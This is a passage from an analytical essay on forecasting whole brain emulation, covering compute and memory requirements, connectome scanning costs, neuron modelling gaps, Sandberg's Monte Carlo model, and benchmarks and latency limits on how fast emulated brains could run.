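If computing doubles every T years, then raising the requirement from C₁ to C₂ delays the date by

T × log₂(C₂/C₁).

Each tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years at a two-year doubling time. The table measures the delay from Kurzweil's 10¹⁶.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What the computer must reproduce | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
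| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | The brain's abilities, in efficient code | 13 years earlier |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | The brain's abilities, with the right software | 7 years earlier |
| Kurzweil, lower | 10¹⁶ | The brain's functions | none |
| Roadmap, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | Each neuron's spikes | 13 years later |
| Kurzweil, upper | 10¹⁹ | A particular person | 20 years later |
| Roadmap, electrophysiology | 10²² | Ion channels and branches | 40 years later |
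| Roadmap, top of the range | 10³⁰ | Molecular detail | 93 years later |

Moving from 10¹⁶ to 10²² therefore adds about 40 years. At the 1.7-year doubling time of recent AI chips it adds 34 years, and at the 3.7 years that Coyle and Hampton measured for GPUs between 2015 and 2022 it adds 74. The forecast date for emulation depends most on the level of detail assumed, so a forecast that doesn't name one is incomplete.

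The delay also depends on computing per dollar continuing to double. Reaching 10²² operations a second today would take ten million H100s running at their peak rate. Buying them and powering them for five years would cost about $330 billion at 2023 prices. Ho and colleagues estimated a limit for current types of chip that leaves room for about eleven more doublings of computing per dollar, after which the same emulation would still cost about $145 million. A government could pay that, but it is far more than the $1,000 Kurzweil forecast for a brain's worth of computing.

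A larger budget can substitute for some hardware progress. A project with a billion dollars can buy a thousand times as much computing as one with a million, which equals about ten doublings, or twenty years of progress at one doubling every two years. The first emulation could therefore run decades before emulations become cheap.

### Memory and data movement

A brain simulation has to keep the current state of every neuron and synapse in memory, so counting operations alone understates the hardware it needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10¹⁴ operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's newest AI chips in 2025, can perform that many operations but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the simulation would need four to seven chips for memory alone.

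At their figure of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much would take 16,000 to 32,000 chips. The arithmetic would take about 10,000 chips even at the 10¹⁹ operations a second worked out above, assuming every chip ran at its peak.

The chips could not run at their peak, because data would not arrive fast enough. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory, so it takes 24 milliseconds to read all 80 gigabytes once. A simulation that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds would need to do this 240 times faster. The spikes also have to travel between chips, which is even slower.

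Programmers can avoid much of this traffic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Neurons in the human cortex often fire 0.5 to 4 times a second at rest, so a typical synapse would need a few updates a second instead of 10,000. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this method to cut the computing by several orders of magnitude. It works less well for detailed neuron models, whose voltages change continuously, and it doesn't reduce the memory needed to store idle synapses.

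Chip designers have also improved memory more slowly than arithmetic. According to figures in the 2025 report, peak arithmetic speed has grown threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they exchange data 1.4-fold. The doubling times are about 1.3, 2.9 and 4.1 years. A tenfold increase in requirements would add four years to the wait if arithmetic were the bottleneck, and nearly fourteen if the links between chips were. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, an American supercomputer of 2024, does arithmetic 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator did in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

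### Scanning a brain

To map the wiring of a brain, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which.

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals. The largest are of adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons. Scientists took five years to digitise the one used in a 2024 fly model. For the mouse, the largest finished volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have fully proofread only about 2% of those neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth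 of the brain. At its first release, reviewers had proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, spending more than three and a half hours on each. The complete human maps that Kurzweil expected in the 2020s are still a long way off.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse connectome would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay that grew out of the work on the 2025 report, cites these figures but now projects about $100 million and five years because of three recent advances.

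Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it up to about twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. It also preserves chemical labels that electron microscopes miss. The non-profit E11 Bio is developing protein barcodes that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so software can match the two ends of a neuron even when it can't trace the stretch between them. Google's PATHFINDER automates much of the proofreading and, in a preprint, sped up the work 84-fold.

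The new projection is possible but depends on most of this going well. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 gives $83 million to $250 million, so a $100 million project would need proofreading costs at the bottom of that range, or barcodes good enough to replace much of the proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues call barcoding unproven at scale. The barcodes have to reach nearly every neuron, and the best virus they mention for delivering them through the bloodstream reaches 5% to 20% of cells.

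Expansion microscopy is also still slow. One recent project imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would take about 370 years to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres. Electron microscopes would take about 80 machine-years, by the 2025 report's figures. Expansion microscopy is attractive mainly because its microscopes are much cheaper and engineers have hardly begun to speed it up.

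Brain scanning has improved more slowly than computing, contrary to Kurzweil's expectation. In 2025 dollars, mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, so the cost has halved about every five years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, projects that the cost will fall towards $1 by 2030, which would require a halving every nine months. Mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 each and $86 billion at $1. Imaging a human brain within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds.

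### From a map to a working model

A connectome shows where the synapses are but not how strongly each one acts, how each neuron responds to its inputs, or how either changes with experience. Modellers have to supply these from other evidence. The simplest common model of a neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire, has one equation:

τ × du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R × I.

Here u is the neuron's voltage, u₀ its resting level, I the incoming current, R the cell's resistance, and τ the time over which the voltage leaks away. When u passes a threshold, the model neuron fires and its voltage resets. Simulating this model takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which includes the ion channels that produce the spike, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations. Modellers can apply it separately to each branch of the cell.

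These models reproduce the firing of many neurons well once modellers have fitted them to recordings. But nobody can record from every neuron in a mammal's brain, so for large brains researchers must learn to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. One encouraging experiment, which combined electrical recording with electron microscopy in one part of the mouse cortex, found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

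Learning is harder to model. Both reference models in the 2025 report leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory, so neither could form new memories. The best known of several rules for these changes strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. This rule fails to capture some effects of firing rate and bursts. Testing a better one would require watching the same synapses for hours or days, but the imaging that shows them in full detail works only on a dead brain. An emulation without correct learning rules might behave like the original brain for a short time and then diverge, so it would be poorly suited to designing the next generation of chips.

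The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that emulating a brain takes much more than a map of its wiring. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers published their wiring in 1986. After forty years of progress in chips, a home computer can comfortably run a model of the worm, yet the best models reproduce only a few of its behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues describe BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that simulates 136 of the neurons in detail and crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. Its makers checked their model neurons against direct electrical recordings for only five cells and inferred the rest.

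The worm's wiring diagram leaves out much of the signalling. When researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the response across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict. The worm also uses more than 300 neuropeptides, chemical messengers that can act between cells that aren't directly connected, and no existing simulation includes them. Even among worms of the same age and sex, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ.

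The other part is a lack of recordings. Researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, for a few minutes at a time, because the animal bends and its neurons move. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolated from how the networks' errors fell with more data, and estimate that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

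A worm emulation may still be possible. The work has been scattered across small laboratories, and no institute has collected all the measurements from the same animals. The fruit fly may be easier to emulate in some respects, since its neurons rely more on spikes. In the 2024 fly model, which uses the fly's real wiring, simulated sugar signals produced activity that matched recordings reasonably well, but the model covers only feeding and grooming.

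Computers can already simulate as many neurons as a human brain contains, but the data needed to connect them accurately are lacking. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 GPUs. They had no wiring diagram, so they extrapolated the connections from a scan of one researcher's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation showed that a machine can update that many model neurons, but it did not copy the researcher's brain.

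### Sandberg's model: the slowest input sets the date

An emulation needs the computing, the scan and the neuron models together, so it cannot arrive before the last of them. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this into a forecast with the rule

T = max(T_hardware, T_scan, T_neuroscience).

Brain emulation can't happen until computing, scans and neuron models are all ready, which delays it more than one might expect. If each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5³, or 12.5%. For that combined chance to reach 50%, each would need to be about 79% likely to be ready by 2050.

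Sandberg ran his simulation 100,000 times, drawing each input at random. In each run he picked a level of detail, centred on the roadmap's electrophysiology level, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. He then fitted an S-curve to a random resampling of past hardware data to estimate when the budget would buy enough computing. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within the next 30 years and take about a decade, with a wide spread. The neuroscience would start at the same time, but its duration varied even more because he saw no good way to predict how long an open scientific problem would take.

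He ran the model on Koh and Magee's hardware data and again on Nordhaus's data from 2001.

| Result | Koh and Magee data | Nordhaus data |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which computing never suffices | 20% | 51% |
| Emulation before 2040, if it arrives | 2.4% | 10% |
| First quarter of arrivals | by 2053 | by 2047 |
| Half of arrivals | by 2064 | by 2059 |
| Three-quarters of arrivals | by 2080 | by 2074 |
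| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |

The dates cover only the runs that succeed, and the forecast for all runs depends heavily on which of two reasonable records of past computing is used. With the first data set, half of all runs have succeeded by some date between 2064 and 2080. With the second, the successful runs succeed earlier, but slightly more than half of all runs never do, so the median for all runs is "never".

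Faster chips make emulation arrive earlier only in the runs where hardware is the last requirement to be met. In the others, doubling computing power doesn't change the date, but more of it is available when the science succeeds. Sandberg calls this an overshoot, and in some extreme runs a million dollars would pay for billions of emulations at once. A late breakthrough in neuroscience could therefore have more sudden effects than an early one.

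Sandberg warns that the output largely combines his own guesses. Some of them now look wrong. He left out storage because he expected it to be ready many years before the processing power, but the 2025 report finds that memory and the links between chips limit emulation of mammalian brains more than processing power does. Its summary names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. That suggests giving more weight to the runs where scanning or neuroscience is the last to be ready, though this alone wouldn't show whether the predicted date should be earlier or later.

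### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought neuroscience would be the last requirement to be met, by a wide margin. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, they argued that faster hardware is useless without software to match, and that writing this software requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected that understanding to come slowly because each advance in understanding a natural system uncovers more that needs explaining, an effect they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", and give the variation among neurons as an example.

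They offered no formula, but a simple one shows what the claim implies. Let K be the level of understanding, and suppose that research effort grows as e^(gt) while the effort needed for each further step grows as e^(bK). Then

dK/dt = e^(gt − bK),

and after a while K grows in a straight line, at g/b per year. Exponentially better tools would then yield only steady progress. The size of b decides how steady, and Allen and Greaves had no measurement of it. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) makes a related criticism, that an argument about progress being too slow needs some measure of how fast progress is and how far it has to go.

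Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that they had overestimated the brain's complexity. The genome contains the brain's design, and he estimated that it compresses to about 50 million bytes, less than many computer programs. The brain itself contains far more information, he argued, because it repeats the same patterns of circuitry many times and then learns from experience. Researchers would need to understand the patterns, not each of their billions of occurrences.

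This is a good argument about building a machine that learns as a brain does, though reading a brain's design from a genome would also require knowing how cells carry out its instructions. It helps much less with emulation, because a particular person's memories are not in the genome. Even at one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a description of them would be two million times as long as Kurzweil's compressed genome, and a scanner would have to measure all of it.

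Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that understanding is unnecessary because scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. He is right that copying a brain does not require a theory of cognition. But Allen and Greaves had already answered that even with a perfect scan, the modeller would still need to know how the parts behave. Evidence from the worm *C. elegans* supports their answer, since researchers have had a map of its nervous system for four decades and still do not know how its parts behave.

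Progress in AI since 2011 counts against both sides. Allen and Greaves expected the brake to slow artificial intelligence too, but engineers trained large networks on large amounts of data, and these systems came to match or exceed people at Go, reading comprehension and parts of mathematics and programming. This did not require the understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Kurzweil was much closer to the truth about machine abilities, but he had expected the methods to come from scanning and reverse-engineering the brain, and the progress owed little to that work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* describes the design of these systems as fundamentally different from that of brains.

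Allen and Greaves have been more accurate about emulation itself, although the complexity brake may not be why progress has been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains, and the summary puts funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. By Epoch AI's count, buyers spent about 120 times that annual amount on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 alone. A field this small might progress slowly even if its problems were not getting harder. The cost of mapping connectomes has fallen, lately with help from AI, which suggests that money and engineering can speed up neuron tracing as they did computing. Nobody has comparable evidence yet for learning rules or for inferring a neuron's behaviour from its structure.

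The Allen Institute, which Paul Allen co-founded, said in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. One of its investigators helped to write the 2025 report, so the estimate is not independent. The small animals will provide the better test of how much detail an emulation needs. If a model fitted to a scanned fly predicts behaviour that researchers did not use to fit it, they will have a first measure of that detail, and the range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ should begin to narrow.

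## Whether better hardware makes an emulated brain think faster

According to the third step of the argument, further progress in computing will make a working emulation faster, or make it cheaper and so more numerous. Anyone who concludes that an emulation will think twice as fast when computing power doubles has assumed the first outcome. Whether it does depends on how much of the simulation a computer can run in parallel and how much has to wait for earlier steps to finish.

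### Serial speed and throughput

Throughput is the amount of work a machine completes in a given time, while serial speed is how fast it completes steps that must be done in order. A baker who buys a second oven can bake twice as many loaves an hour, but each loaf still takes forty minutes. How fast an emulation thinks depends on serial speed, because each state of a brain depends on the state just before it.

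Until about 2005, chipmakers made chips faster by raising clock rates. A chip's clock sets how many times a second its circuits advance, so a faster clock speeds up every program, including one whose steps must run in order. If clock rates had kept doubling every two years instead of stalling at 3 to 4 GHz, they would now be more than a thousand times higher, and an emulation would have sped up with them. The extra processor cores in newer chips help only as far as programmers can divide the work among them.

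Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out the limit in 1967. If a share p of a task speeds up s times and the rest does not speed up at all, the whole task speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

As s grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), because the part that cannot run in parallel soon takes up most of the running time. The table shows the speed-up from dividing the parallel share perfectly among more processors.

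| Parallel share of the work | 10 processors | 100 processors | 1,000 processors | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A brain seems well suited to parallel computing, since its billions of neurons all work at once and a computer can assign a few to each processor. But the computer has to simulate successive moments in order. With the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, one second of brain activity takes 10,000 steps. At the speed of a biological brain, a 3 GHz processor has 300,000 clock cycles for each step. At a thousand times that speed, it has 300 cycles for all the calculations and messages the step requires.

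Engineers measure how well a program uses additional machines in two ways. To test strong scaling, they run the same problem on more machines and see how much sooner it finishes. To test weak scaling, they enlarge the problem along with the machine and see whether the time stays the same. Only strong scaling makes a given mind faster, because weak scaling uses the extra machines to simulate a bigger brain. Strong scaling is also harder to achieve, because adding machines leaves each processor with less work to do between messages.

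### One cycle of a simulation

Neuroscientists use the cortical microcircuit, a model published by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann in 2014, as a standard test of simulation speed. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, and uses the simple leaky integrate-and-fire equation for each neuron. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each cycle of such a simulation into four phases.

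In the first phase, every processor updates its own neurons by one step and records which have fired. In the second, the processors collect these spikes into short lists. At the model's average firing rate of 3.2 spikes a second, only about 25 of the 77,000 neurons fire in any one step. In the third phase, the processors exchange their lists, and none can continue until the spikes it needs have arrived. Finally, they deliver the spikes. Each neuron has about 3,900 outgoing synapses, so 25 spikes mean nearly 100,000 deliveries. For each delivery, a processor must look up the synapse's target, delay and strength, then add the strength to the input the target will receive after the delay.

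Of the four phases, only updating the neurons is mostly arithmetic, and it took the least time on Schöfmann and colleagues' machine. It therefore took at most a quarter of the total time, so by Amdahl's law even instantaneous updates would speed up that simulation by no more than a third. Delivery took the longest because it consists largely of fetching small items from scattered places in memory.

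Uneven work across threads, or streams of instructions, adds to the delay. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that each thread handles 2.7 active synapses per step on average, but that the busiest of the 35,000 threads handles about 18, and the others have to wait for it. Adding threads reduces the average load faster than it reduces the load on the busiest thread, so part of the extra capacity goes unused.

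### The speed record for a piece of cortex

The usual measure of speed is the real-time factor, the computer time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 0.5 means the simulation runs twice as fast as the biological process. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a history of the benchmark, reports that one second of the microcircuit's activity took several minutes to simulate when Potjans and Diesmann introduced it. The table gives the main results from that history, followed by the 2026 record.

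| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Times life speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, first attempt | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2018 | 12 machines with ordinary CPUs | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2018 | 1 GPU | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2021 | 1 GPU | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 2 machines with ordinary CPUs | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 | 4 |
| 2023 | 1 GPU | 0.27 | 3.7 |
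| 2023 | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 | 20 |
| 2026 | 4 IPUs | 0.044 | 22.7 |

SpiNNaker is a computer that the University of Manchester designed for simulating neurons. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), its designers held it to a strict standard, distinguishing a simulation that keeps up with real time at every step from one that only finishes on time overall. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for a particular task. The IPU, made by the British company Graphcore for AI, has 1,472 cores, each with its own small memory beside it.

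Better hardware did make this piece of cortex run faster. Between 2018 and 2023, the time on a single GPU fell by a factor of 6.8, so speed doubled every 1.8 years. Senk and colleagues explain why a trend like this might follow Moore's law. Halving the width of a chip's features lets four times as many transistors fit in the same area, and if the program can use them all, the real-time factor falls fourfold. The real-time factor should therefore vary with the square of the feature size. The GPUs went from a 12-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one, so the expected speedup is a factor of 5.8, close to the observed 6.8.

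Schöfmann and colleagues cite this work for their conclusion that the gains on CPUs, GPUs and SpiNNaker largely followed improvements in hardware, with FPGAs as the exception. Senk and colleagues are more cautious about the causes. They could not separate the effects of hardware and software, because new hardware usually came with new software and old software is hard to run on new machines. SpiNNaker's twentyfold improvement in 2019, however, came from software that distributed the neurons' work better over chips of the same type.

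The largest jump, in 2023, came from a change of design. A team at RWTH Aachen University built a cluster of FPGA boards with a custom routing system for spikes. It ran the microcircuit five times as fast as the previous year's FPGA system, although both used 28-nanometre chips. The 2026 record also depends on design. The IPU's clock runs at 1.85 GHz, about half the rate of Intel's processors in 2004, but the whole microcircuit fits into the memory beside the IPU's cores, so they rarely wait for data. At this speed, a day of the circuit's activity takes about an hour to simulate.

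The record improved by only 11% between 2023 and 2026, but few groups compete for it, so this alone does not show that speeds are approaching a limit. A test in the 2026 study gives better evidence. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of IPUs from four to eight, the speed fell from 22.7 times biological speed to at most 15.6. Each step took at least 6.4 microseconds, up from 4.4, even though each core had half as many neurons. Amdahl's law alone would predict a smaller gain from the extra chips, but the simulation slowed down because messages had further to travel and more cores had to coordinate at every step.

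Schöfmann and colleagues point out that adding IPUs would help more with a larger model or one with more complicated neurons, because there would be more computing to divide. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), the study behind the two-machine CPU result, gives another reason for optimism. Larger networks are necessarily less densely connected, so they should be easier to simulate relative to their size.

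However, the benchmark omits much of what an emulation needs. The synapses in these runs do not learn, and Senk and colleagues expect simulations with learning to take longer. The standard accuracy checks compare statistics such as firing rates with those of a reference run. The results are the same even if a programmer replaces each synapse's individual strength with one average value for each group of neurons. In an emulation of a person, those individual strengths would hold the memories, so a program could not average them to save time.

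### Simulations at the scale of a brain

The largest brain simulations still run slower than a biological brain. Fudan University's simulation of 86 billion neurons took 65 seconds to compute one biological second when its neurons fired about seven times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. Lu and colleagues published the work in 2024, after a preprint, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). A straight line through the two results suggests that a biological second would still take about 49 seconds to compute if no neurons fired.

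| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Computing per biological second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain scale, Fudan, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 seconds |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 seconds |
| Human cortex scale, JUPITER, 2025 | 20 billion | 100 trillion | 23,536 chips | projection, no run |
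| Human brain scale, CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not stated |

The mouse cortex simulation ran nearly as slowly as the human-scale network, although it had about 9,600 times fewer neurons. University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of 86 connected regions that follows electrical signals down the branches of each cell. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments. By contrast, the Fudan simulation used simple neurons and appears to have advanced in steps of one millisecond, ten times as long as the microcircuit's. The Fudan team found that steps of this length gave errors of around 5% in the neurons' voltages after one second, and these errors tended to grow with time.

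The JUPITER figures are estimates of the size of network that would fit on the machine, a supercomputer at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany. It has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025). In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran networks on up to 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy. They estimated from these and partial runs that 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses could fit on JUPITER. This weak-scaling result shows how large a network could become as the machine grows, but not how fast it would run.

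CerebroSim, a simulator from Sun Yat-sen University in China, provides the best evidence on strong scaling at this size. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a network with as many neurons as a human brain on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The network ran nearly 3.8 times as fast on 18,432 nodes as on 4,608, which is 94% of the ideal fourfold gain. A network half as large kept 93% of the ideal gain when it went from 2,304 nodes to 9,216, but only 71% when it went from 2,304 to 18,432. The final doubling of nodes made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node then had too little computing to do while it waited for spikes.

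Feng and colleagues also report 91% weak-scaling efficiency for the main part of the simulation. Their computations took about 2,900 seconds, but they do not state how much biological time this covered, so readers cannot calculate a real-time factor.

These results suggest that better hardware would speed up human-scale simulations considerably at first. CerebroSim had about 7,700 neurons for each core, compared with 13 in the record run of the microcircuit, so its work could be divided much further among additional cores. A simulation that takes 65 seconds per biological second needs about six doublings of speed to run in real time, which would take 12 years at two years per doubling. But *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) identifies memory and communication, rather than computation, as the bottleneck. The speed at which chips exchange data has doubled only about every 4.1 years, so six doublings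 would take about 25 years unless programmers found ways to send less data.

None of these simulations reproduces an actual brain. CerebroSim uses magnetic resonance scans to set the number of neurons in each small region and the pattern of connections between regions, but these scans do not show single neurons or synapses. It draws the individual connections at random and never changes them. Feng and colleagues use this to save memory. Their program can regenerate a synapse from a random seed when needed instead of storing it, which cut memory use to 22% of the original in one test. This method would not work for a particular person's synapses, because no seed would generate them.

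Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* relays a comment on the Jülich project from Thomas Nowotny, a University of Sussex professor who has built several of the GPU simulators. Nowotny said that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

### How message delays limit speed

Eventually a simulation that runs on many machines reaches a limit that more computing cannot remove. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, however short the message. Feng and colleagues measured a latency of 1.07 microseconds for one hop across LineShine's network. Suppose that spikes have to cross the network after every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, which is 100 microseconds. Even if all the calculations took no time at all, the simulation could run at most

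100 / 1.07 ≈ 93

times as fast as life. If the calculations took another microsecond per step, the limit would fall to 48. If the message needed three hops, it would be 31, before any computing.

Adding processors does not raise this limit. Neither does adding network bandwidth, because the messages that carry spikes are very small. In CerebroSim they averaged 357 bytes, whereas network links approach their full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. A link with ten times the bandwidth would deliver such a message hardly any sooner.

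Network latency has improved, though. Senk and colleagues give 5 microseconds for an older version of InfiniBand, a common type of supercomputer network, and 0.5 for a modern one, which limit the speed to 20 and 200 times life respectively. GPUs add their own delay. Starting a task on the GPU takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one leading simulator starts four tasks per step. This adds at least 10 microseconds to every step and limits the speed to ten times life, even on a single GPU with no network.

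Programmers can raise the limit by using the brain's own delays. A nerve signal takes time to reach its target, so a spike that leaves one machine may not be due at another for many steps. The machines can therefore wait as long as the shortest delay between them before exchanging spikes. In CerebroSim the delays averaged 75.7 steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a spike with an average delay would have about 7.6 milliseconds to arrive, and the limit from one hop would rise to about 7,000 times life speed.

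But the shortest delays in CerebroSim are only one step long, so spikes with those delays must be sent immediately. Feng and colleagues send them first, then use the remaining time to send spikes that are needed later. This made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with the standard method of exchanging messages. A better arrangement would put neurons with short connections on the same chip, so that only slow, long-distance signals crossed the network. This suits brains fairly well, because most short delays are between nearby neurons. If every connection between machines had a delay of at least one millisecond, the limit would be about 930.

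The other solution is to make the hardware more compact, as the IPU study did, but an emulated human brain would not fit into such a compact machine. Schöfmann and colleagues store each synapse in 7 bytes, and one IPU has about 0.9 gigabytes of memory beside its cores. The 100 trillion synapses of a human-scale network would therefore fill nearly 780,000 IPUs. These would occupy a very large building, so messages between them would again have to travel far. To combine the speed of the small machine with the capacity of the large one, engineers would have to pack far more memory close to the processors. Shrinking chips further would help, so better hardware could still raise the limit, though not necessarily at the rate of Moore's law.

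### Hanson's case for much faster emulations

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's trend, expects much higher speeds. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of brain emulations, he suggests that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times as fast as a person, and that some could run about a million times as fast. He points out that neurons take milliseconds to react, while electronic circuits switch in less than a billionth of a second. Because brains also work in parallel, he expects the owner of an emulation to be able to buy more speed by adding processors, at a cost roughly proportional to speed over a wide range.

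Signal speeds give some support to his figures. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and signals in a cable or optical fibre travel more than a million times as fast. If an electronic brain were no larger than a living one, its signals could cross it about a million times faster. If it were a thousand times as wide, about 150 metres across, the advantage would fall to roughly a thousand. So a machine that filled a large building could in principle reach Hanson's typical speed if the switches along the way added almost no delay, but a millionfold speed-up would require a machine about the size of a brain.

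Researchers have already built electronic neurons that run 10,000 times as fast as biological ones. In BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, each neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage follows the neuron's equation continuously instead of advancing in steps. This is the best evidence for Hanson's view, because the circuit's speed doesn't depend on a clock. A 3 GHz digital processor could not simulate neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds at a million times biological speed, because it would have only about a third of a clock tick for each step.

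Analogue hardware has limited capacity and is hard to change. Only a reduced version of the microcircuit fits on BrainScaleS at present. Each neuron circuit on its successor, BrainScaleS-2, accepts 256 synapses, but a neuron in the microcircuit needs 3,880 on average, so Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full model would need more than 2,000 chips. An emulation would also need circuits that reproduce whichever features of real neurons matter. If neuroscientists later found that they had left one out, they could correct a program quickly but would have to manufacture new analogue chips.

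Senk and colleagues doubted that CPUs and GPUs would simulate the microcircuit at even ten times real time without major progress in algorithms, though they thought a hundred times plausible for specialised designs such as FPGAs. The microcircuit has only 77,000 neurons, about a millionth as many as a human brain. Hanson assumes that adding processors increases speed proportionately, but in the IPU experiment eight chips were slower than four. He could answer that a whole brain has much more work to divide and that a society with working emulations would design chips for them. Both points are reasonable, but no experiment has tested them at speeds close to a thousand times real time.

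Electricity would also be a constraint. The IPUs used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse. If a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and each receives one spike a second, an emulation using the same energy per event would draw 1.3 megawatts at life speed. At a thousand times life speed it would draw 1.3 gigawatts, somewhat more than the largest AI data centres now use. At a million times life speed it would draw 1.3 terawatts, over a third of the electricity the world generates.

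A living brain shows that far less energy can be enough. Senk and colleagues estimate that it uses between 19 and 760 millionths of a billionth of a joule per event, at least 17,000 times less than the IPUs. If simulations of neurons gained the full 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think possible for today's type of chip, the emulation running at a thousand times life speed would need about 6 megawatts, which a company could supply today. The emulation running at a million times life speed would still need about 6 gigawatts, and its engineers would have to remove the resulting heat from a machine small enough for signals to arrive on time.

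## Whether emulated minds would become cheaper and more numerous

Cheaper computing could increase the number of emulations even if no single emulation ever ran faster. If C is the computing available for emulations and c is the computing that each one needs, the number that can run at once is

N = C / c.

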